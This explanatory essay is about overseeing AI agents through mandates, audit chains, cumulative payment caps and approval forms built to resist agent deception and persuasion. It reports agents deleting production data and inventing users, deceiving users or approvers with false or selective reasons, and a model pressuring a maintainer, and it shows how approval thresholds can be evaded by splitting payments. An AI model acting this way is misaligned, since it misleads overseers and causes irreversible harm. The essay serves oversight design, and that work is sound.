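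None of this stops an agent from misusing the authority it has. The comparison also requires precise mandates, which should list databases, amounts and times. Permission to read one customer's file is clearly narrower than permission to read all of them, but a program can't tell whether "tidy the archive" is narrower than "manage storage". A company also shouldn't count on the last agent in the chain to question a bad order. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions that people or agents carry out without thinking critically about them. It recommends building agents that recognize ambiguous requests and ask a person. That would help, but an agent that receives only a list of twelve databases to delete may not find the request ambiguous.

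An auditor can check a delegation chain by picking a few high-stakes actions and tracing each one back to a named person. The warning signs are two agents using the same key, a mandate that lasts longer than the one it came from, and an action with no mandate behind it. Many companies would struggle with this test. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that only 28% of organizations can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor.

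Ganesan's design would make tracing easier. The authenticator signs a record each time it allows or refuses an action. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove a record without breaking the chain. The services the agent uses also receive the latest hash. The design misses work that needs no login, such as editing local files, because that work doesn't go through the authenticator. An administrator could also stop the authenticator, though this would leave a visible gap.

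### Four hundred small payments

One approval can also cover actions over a long period. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported on limited internal use of a model that works autonomously for very long periods. OpenAI found that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve. It paused access to the model and added the monitor mentioned earlier, which reviews the whole run. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions when OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, and the actions they missed were of low severity. This result is encouraging, although OpenAI had built the safeguards with those failures in mind.

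OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Huang describes a researcher who told an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until she agreed. The agent lost that instruction from its memory and deleted messages in bulk. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions can disappear this way, so the service that carries out the actions should enforce it.

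Huang argues that most oversight applies to single operations, while harm builds up in their combined outcome. An approval record could list 47 separate consents without showing what they led to. The general point is good, but one of Huang's main examples doesn't fit it well. A coding agent made by Replit deleted 1,206 executives' records on the ninth day of a project and invented 4,000 users. Requiring approval to destroy production data could have stopped the deletion without anyone reviewing the whole sequence of operations.

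Suppose an agent may pay up to $1,000 without asking, and in one day it makes 400 payments of $900. Each payment is within the limit, but the total is $360,000. Halving the limit wouldn't help, because the agent could spend the same amount in 720 payments of $500. The table compares four rules.

| Rule | Reviewers' time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves payments over $1,000 | None | All 400 payments go out |
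| A person approves every payment | 20 hours, at three minutes each | Each payment looks ordinary, and nobody sees the total |
| Two keyholders approve a plan | Perhaps an hour between them | Both see the total and the payees, and the service blocks any other payment |
| The service caps payments at $10,000 a day | None until the twelfth payment | $9,900 goes out and the rest wait for a person |

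Approving every payment takes the most work of any option and is one of the weakest safeguards. The approver gets 400 chances to notice a problem, but each payment may look normal on its own.

A plan works well if the company knows in advance what it wants. Some coding tools already ask users to approve the intended end result before the agent writes any code, according to Huang. Drawing on *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Huang suggests that an instruction whose outcome nobody can specify is a license to act. Plenty of useful work depends on such instructions, including answering customers' complaints and paying small refunds. A cumulative limit suits this work better than a plan, because nobody has to predict each payment.

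The service should apply the daily cap to the previous 24 hours. If the total resets at midnight, an agent could make eleven payments just before and eleven just after, for $19,800 within minutes. Agents that share a purpose should also share a cap, because ten agents with separate caps could pay out $99,000 a day. A daily cap alone would only delay the 400 payments, which would take 37 days at eleven a day. A monthly cap of $50,000 would stop them on the sixth day.

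The company will sometimes have 400 genuine bills to pay on the same day, and a person will have to raise the cap. That person should first see the running total, the payees and the reason. Raising the cap should take as many keyholders as a single payment of the new total would. Otherwise the agent could pay out $360,000 with the approval of one person who isn't allowed to approve that sum alone.

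Cumulative limits work only when the harm adds up in one unit, such as dollars, deleted records or people who receive a message. A mixed sequence, such as reading a file, opening an account and changing an alarm, requires a monitor that considers the whole session, as OpenAI's does. An auditor can look for both kinds of harm by grouping a week's actions by requester, payee and purpose, then asking whether anyone would have approved each group as a single request. A cluster of payments just under the threshold deserves a closer look, though the explanation may be a $900 subscription.

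### Who answers for a bad approval

After an accident, the person who approved the action is much easier to identify than the people who designed the gate. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame often falls on the nearest operator for this reason. Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone", which Passi and Singh also use, by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Designers, managers and regulators may have had more control over what happened, but only the operator was there and had the formal power to intervene.

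One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging, and the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level. The operators inferred the level from another reading, which misled them, and they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error. Another is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognize her, and the car's built-in emergency braking didn't work while that software was driving. The local police chief nevertheless suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

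The closest parallel to an approval gate is autopilot certification, as Elish describes it. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. A company makes the same mistake if it counts a gate as successful whenever it collects a valid signature, because every bad approval is then the approver's fault by definition.

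Elish chose these cases to illustrate the argument, so they don't show how often operators take the blame for a system's failure. The operators at Three Mile Island did make serious mistakes, and the safety driver may have been looking at her phone. Elish also writes about public blame, not legal liability. And operators aren't always blamed. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the lawsuits focused on the machine and its maker. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software.

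*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tests a related question, how responsible overseers feel when an AI system limits their options. In the experiment, 274 people watched a simulated delivery drone get into trouble ten times. Each time, the screen listed six possible responses, and the AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. Participants could also reject them all. In the last round every response led to a crash, and participants then rated their responsibility for it. Those with one available response felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference.

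The participants were novices with seven seconds to decide and nothing real to lose, and the study didn't measure how much other people would blame them, so it can't confirm Elish's argument. But an ordinary approval gate offers one action and a chance to refuse it, much like the choice given to the group with one available response. Across all the groups, participants rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. The comparison isn't exact, because refusing a deletion usually does prevent it. Still, a company that uses approvers as a formality may get a name for its records without the care that naming someone was supposed to encourage.

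Giving approvers a real alternative is easy. They could send a request back with a question, approve it for three databases instead of twelve, or postpone it until the owner returns. Faas and colleagues warn against fake alternatives, and an option nobody could sensibly choose wouldn't help.

A good reply to Elish is that a named approver has a reason to be careful, while someone who won't have to answer for an approval has little to lose by giving it without looking. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since society can't hold a machine accountable in the same way. But feeling responsible doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the drone experiment, the group that felt least responsible made the best choices in the first nine rounds, because the AI had left it only the correct response. The missile officers had their names on the roster and their careers at stake,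 yet some of them left the door open because they expected to get away with it.

Deterrence works best on behavior that people control and others can detect. Keyholders should therefore answer for lending a key, approving a request without opening the evidence, or ignoring a warning they saw, but not for a false display or a total nobody showed them. If the 400 payments turn out to be fraudulent, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the $1,000 threshold without a daily cap. If a helper agent had more authority than it should have, the person who signed the mandate has to explain why. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* also separates owning an agent from giving it permission to act, so Alice is still accountable for her agent after its permission to trade has expired.

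The company should write these responsibilities into the rule before anything goes wrong. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicized accident, when investigators have had little time to examine the system and everyone already knows who approved the action.

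## Protecting keyholders from persuasion and deception

A keyholder can use the right device, read the exact action on a trustworthy screen, take plenty of time and still approve something disastrous, because the agent requesting the action often supplies the facts that make it look sensible. Suppose an agent asks to delete the backups of twelve old databases. The tablet lists all twelve correctly, and the keyholder's signature will authorize nothing else. But the keyholder also has to know whether anyone still needs the data, and the only evidence is a note from the agent claiming that nobody does. If the note is wrong and the keyholder trusts it, they will authorize the deletion of data that someone still needs.

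A keyholder can see an accurate display of an action and still be given false reasons to approve it. Bybit's signers had a different problem, because their display misstated the transaction. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* that users often see only an agent's final report, so the agent has more information about what happened than the person judging it. The agent may give false reasons without intending to mislead anyone, because it misread a log or is repeating a false statement from an email that somebody wrote to fool it.

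### What a rule should try to block

False statements are the easiest kind of influence to deal with, because people can check them. If the agent writes that a colleague tested the remaining copy on Tuesday, the backup system's log will show whether anyone did. A rule should exclude such a statement from the evidence until a source the agent can't alter confirms it.

Misleading omissions are harder to stop. The agent might correctly report that nobody has opened eleven of the databases since March and not mention the twelfth. Every summary leaves something out, so a rule can't forbid omissions, but it can specify which facts a request must include.

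Pressure, such as repeated messages or mentions of an impatient manager, contains no information about whether the action is safe, so a rule can block it without making the keyholder's decision worse. The simplest rule bans all contact between the agent and the keyholders outside the request itself, so that nobody has to judge whether a message was a polite reminder or pressure.

Keyholders should be able to hear honest arguments from the agent, within limits. If the agent has noticed that the old backups contain customer data the company is legally required to erase, the keyholders need to know. But an honest argument and a selective one can look identical to a keyholder. The rule therefore has to control where the facts come from and how the agent communicates, and cannot depend on anyone guessing the agent's motives.

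### When the agent deceives its user

In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues built a simulated workplace in which 303 people each completed three tasks with an agent's help, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. The researchers had tampered with the agents to make them mislead or act against their users. Afterwards, participants answered neutral questions about whether anything had seemed unusual.

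The study compared three warnings. Among people who saw a single notice at the start, 8.6% thought something was or might be wrong, and only 2.7% correctly described the problem. With a reminder beside every reply, 20% thought something was or might be wrong. The most effective warning was an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious, but even then only 25% suspected a problem, and 17.2% described it correctly.

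How much the alert helped depended on the task:

| Task | Noticed something after a notice at the start | Noticed something after an interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question with a web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Choosing transport for a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Handling email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. Comparing travel options in detail is more work than looking over a letter, and people who stopped to think often still couldn't tell what was wrong. A company will therefore probably gain more by showing keyholders the evidence than by telling them to be careful.

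People who missed the deception also often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, apparently because they took these warnings as signs of a well-protected system. A banner reading "protected by two-person approval" might reassure keyholders in the same way. Technical expertise did not help. Among people who saw only the opening notice, 6.8% of technical specialists noticed something, compared with 9.6% of everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance.

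The differences between the warnings are less certain than they look, because the paper gives group sizes of about 100 people per warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. Every task involved deception, so the study can't show how often an alert would make people doubt an honest agent. Participants also had a job to finish and no reason to expect sabotage. A keyholder's job is to look for a reason to refuse, which should make them considerably harder to deceive.

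### Experiments on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models instructed to change people's minds with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The study covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about British policy questions. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the models moved people about 14 points further than a neutral chat did, and the elite debaters moved them about 8 points further. Of the people who started out opposed, 48% ended up in support after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

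In a further test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with a model raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. The sums are small, but the result shows that models can change people's actions as well as their stated opinions.

Knowing more about the issue protected people only slightly. The models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Participants were also very poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation.

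*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to an approval decision, because its questions had right answers. Of the 1,242 people in the experiment, some earned money for answering a quiz correctly and others for steering them towards a particular answer. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by now an old model, argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when a human argued for it. Some people would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, so the ten-point gap is more informative than either figure.

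Not all the evidence shows that AI is more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found an average difference between models and people of 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Results depended heavily on the model, the design of the conversation and the subject. The analysis covered few studies and came before the large 2026 experiments, so it is weak evidence about newer models. The comparison with people matters little for an approval rule, though, because an agent that is only as persuasive as an ordinary colleague can still get a bad request approved.

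### From voters and quiz takers to keyholders

None of these experiments tested trained keyholders, and there are good reasons to expect smaller effects on them. A shift of 14 points on an opinion scale doesn't mean 14% more approvals. Most participants gave opinions on questions where reasonable people disagree, and their answers had no consequences for them. A keyholder answers a yes-or-no question that other records can often settle, and may have to defend the answer later. The policy conversations also lasted a median of 14 minutes, with a model instructed to persuade. Few agents have such instructions, and a company can prevent them from conversing with keyholders.

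Other differences make keyholders easier to persuade. They seldom have a prior opinion about a particular database, and they expect to approve because nearly every request is sound. The agent may also have worked well with their team for months, while the participants were dealing with strangers. In the quiz, half of the model's advice was deliberately wrong, and its influence faded over repeated questions as people discovered that it was unreliable. Keyholders would not learn to discount the advice of an agent that is right 9,999 times in 10,000.

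A company therefore shouldn't use the percentages in its cost calculations. But keyholders probably also struggle to spot false claims in fluent text, and their expertise probably protects them less than they expect. The company can measure the effect on its own keyholders by attaching a misleading explanation to half of its planted requests and comparing the catch rates.

### The Arup fraud

In early 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all fakes. According to Fortune (2024), the employee put aside initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

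Tech Monitor reports that a Hong Kong police superintendent described the call as subtle peer pressure, because it seemed to be full of senior staff. The employee saw several people appear to confirm the instructions, but they were all on one call that the fraudsters had arranged, so together they were no more reliable than a single email.

The employee discovered the fraud by checking with head office in Britain. The company began looking into it a week after the fraudsters first made contact. The same check before the first transfer would probably have prevented the entire loss, and a check just after that transfer could have saved roughly $24 million if the payments were of similar size. The employee had been right to be suspicious, but apparently no rule required a phone call to confirm a suspicious request.

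People ran this fraud, but *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a model under test pressured a software maintainer.

### What the defences cost

Fixed software should write the requests that keyholders read. The agent should submit only the command it wants to run, and the service that would carry it out fills in a template with the facts required for that type of action. Somebody has to build and maintain each template, which may take a week or two. That is practical for the handful of action types that need two keyholders, but not for everything an agent does. A template also covers only the dangers its designers foresaw, so keyholders need a way to ask for more information.

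Using a template also replaces a conversation with a document. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in which a chat with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from a model did. The message still had about two thirds of the chat's effect, so a written note from the agent isn't harmless either. Keyholders with questions should ask the database's owner or another engineer, or send the questions through the service, which can add the answers to the form.

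The service should look up the facts independently of the agent, using accounts the agent can't control. This requires read-only connections to the backup system, the payment ledger or whatever else holds the answer, and each connection must be secured. A bigger difficulty is that agents often maintain company records. If the agent marked a database "unused" yesterday, looking it up today will return the agent's opinion. The request should therefore show who last changed each record, and if the agent can edit every relevant record, a person has to inspect what the records describe.

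**The second keyholder should have had no contact with the agent.** The first keyholder may have worked with the agent all year and come to rely on its judgement. If the second reads the same explanation, the two are more likely to make the same mistakes. An outsider avoids this but takes longer to understand the request. An extra fifteen minutes costs about $25, and it takes some effort to find somebody competent who doesn't use that agent. The first keyholder shouldn't brief the second, because that would pass on the agent's account.

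Before approving an action, a keyholder phones the person it is most likely to hurt and confirms the request, using a number from the staff directory and never one supplied in the request. The keyholder has to place the call because anybody can fake an incoming one. Company chat can't replace the call if agents can post in it under people's names. Confirmation takes perhaps five minutes when the person answers and a day when they don't, so each person keyholders may need to call should have a deputy.

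A one-day waiting period is useful because it gives other people time to object, as long as the service notifies them when it starts. The wait itself will probably do little to weaken persuasion, which fades slowly. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A day's delay is trivial for deleting old backups but serious for an urgent security fix.

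A keyholder who has to justify each refusal to an angry project manager isn't really free to refuse. "I couldn't confirm this" should be a sufficient written reason, and refusals shouldn't count against anyone's performance. Some good work will be late as a result. If keyholders wrongly refuse 5% of sound requests and each of those refusals costs $500 in delay, the average cost is $25 per sound request.

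If the agent repeats a request that the keyholders refused, the service should reject it unless a fact on the form has changed. The service should also show the keyholders every earlier refusal.

### When the agent knows more than the form

Engineers may object that these defences discard the best-informed account of the action, which is the agent's own. The agent may have read 40,000 lines of logs that no keyholder will open. It may know that the backups contain malware and that restoring them would reinfect the company's systems. Keyholders who see only a form with names and dates could refuse a deletion that the company badly needs.

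The evidence supports part of this objection. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people who got truthful advice from the model answered correctly 88.6% of the time and did better than people working alone. An explanation can also expose an honest mistake to the keyholder, such as when the agent writes that it is clearing out test data but the form lists customer records. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, agents sometimes appeared to finish a task, but closer review revealed a shortcut or misaligned data.

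Whether the explanation is worth its risk depends on the stakes. Assume that it prevents all the wrongful refusals in the example above, which saves $25 per request, but lowers the catch rate from 80% to 70%. With the earlier figures for an order to delete backups, the extra expected loss is

0.0001 × 0.10 × $50,000,000 = $500.

Withholding the explanation is better there. For an action that could lose $100,000, showing the explanation adds $1 of expected loss, so the keyholder should see it. The two effects balance at a possible loss of $2.5 million. The ten-point drop in the catch rate is a guess. If explanations turn out to raise the catch rate in tests with planted requests, the company should show them for every class of action.

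In most cases, keyholders can see the agent's explanation without depending on it. They first read the independent evidence and record a provisional decision. The form then reveals the agent's reason in at most 50 words, with each factual claim marked as confirmed, contradicted or unchecked. The limit is based on the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the models normally wrote 294 words per reply. When held to about 55 words and a human writing speed, the models did about as well as elite debaters who had practised against them, so a capped agent is still about as persuasive as a very good human advocate. The cap alone may reduce persuasiveness less, because the experiments changed length and speed together.

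If the explanation turns a keyholder's approval into a refusal, the refusal should stand, but if it turns a refusal into an approval, the keyholder should have to name the fact that made the difference, and somebody should have to confirm that fact without the agent's help. An agent with a complicated case can send the full evidence to an investigator who has time to check it but no power to approve. That might take a day of an engineer's time, which is reasonable for a decision that nobody can reverse.

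### A request form for deleting backups

An agent called archive-3 submits a request to delete the backups of twelve databases from a billing system that closed in March. The deletion service fills in this form and sends it to two keyholders' tablets.

| Field | What the keyholder sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Action | Permanently delete all 36 backups of the 12 databases listed below. Nobody can restore them afterwards. | The command the service will run |
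| 2. Requester | archive-3, under a mandate that Priya Shah signed on November 2 | Register of mandates |
| 3. Copies that would remain | Ten databases: one copy each, last restored successfully on November 20. invoices-2019 and refunds-2019: none. | Backup system |
| 4. Last use | Eleven databases: March. refunds-2019: six days ago. | Access logs |
| 5. Duty to keep | invoices-2019: until June 30, 2027. Others: none recorded. | Legal department's register |
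| 6. Recent changes to the evidence | archive-3 marked refunds-2019 "unused" in the inventory yesterday. | Audit log that no agent can edit |
| 7. Earlier refusals | None | Approval service |
| 8. Owner's answer | Call the owner on the number in the staff directory. Write down who answered and what they said. | Keyholder |
| 9. Provisional decision | Approve, refuse, approve in part or ask a question. Field 10 stays hidden until this is complete. | Keyholder |
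| 10. Agent's reason | "The billing system closed in March." Confirmed. "Nobody uses these databases." Contradicted by field 4. "Deleting the backups saves $4,000 a month." Unchecked. | Agent, with labels added by the service |
| 11. Final decision | The decision, the reason and any fact that changed the keyholder's mind | Keyholder |
| 12. Earliest deletion | 24 hours after the second signature. The service notifies the owners, and anyone on call can cancel. | Approval service |

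Simple software can't check every sentence an agent might write, so the service labels a claim "unchecked" unless it can match the claim to a record. Without field 6, for example, a keyholder who looked up refunds-2019 in the inventory would find "unused" and think an independent source had confirmed the agent's claim.

The first keyholder, Omar, has worked with archive-3 since the summer, while the second, Lena, has never worked with it. Omar restores a sample from one of the ten remaining copies to check that the copy works. Lena phones the owner of refunds-2019, who says the auditors are still using it. Working separately, both decide to approve ten deletions and refuse two, and neither finds cause to reconsider in the agent's reason.

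The keyholders' approval can't carry over to the shorter list, so the service writes a new request for the ten databases, and each keyholder reads and signs it. At twenty minutes per keyholder, the review costs about $67. The other two sets of backups stay where they are, and archive-3 can't request either again until the records on the form change.
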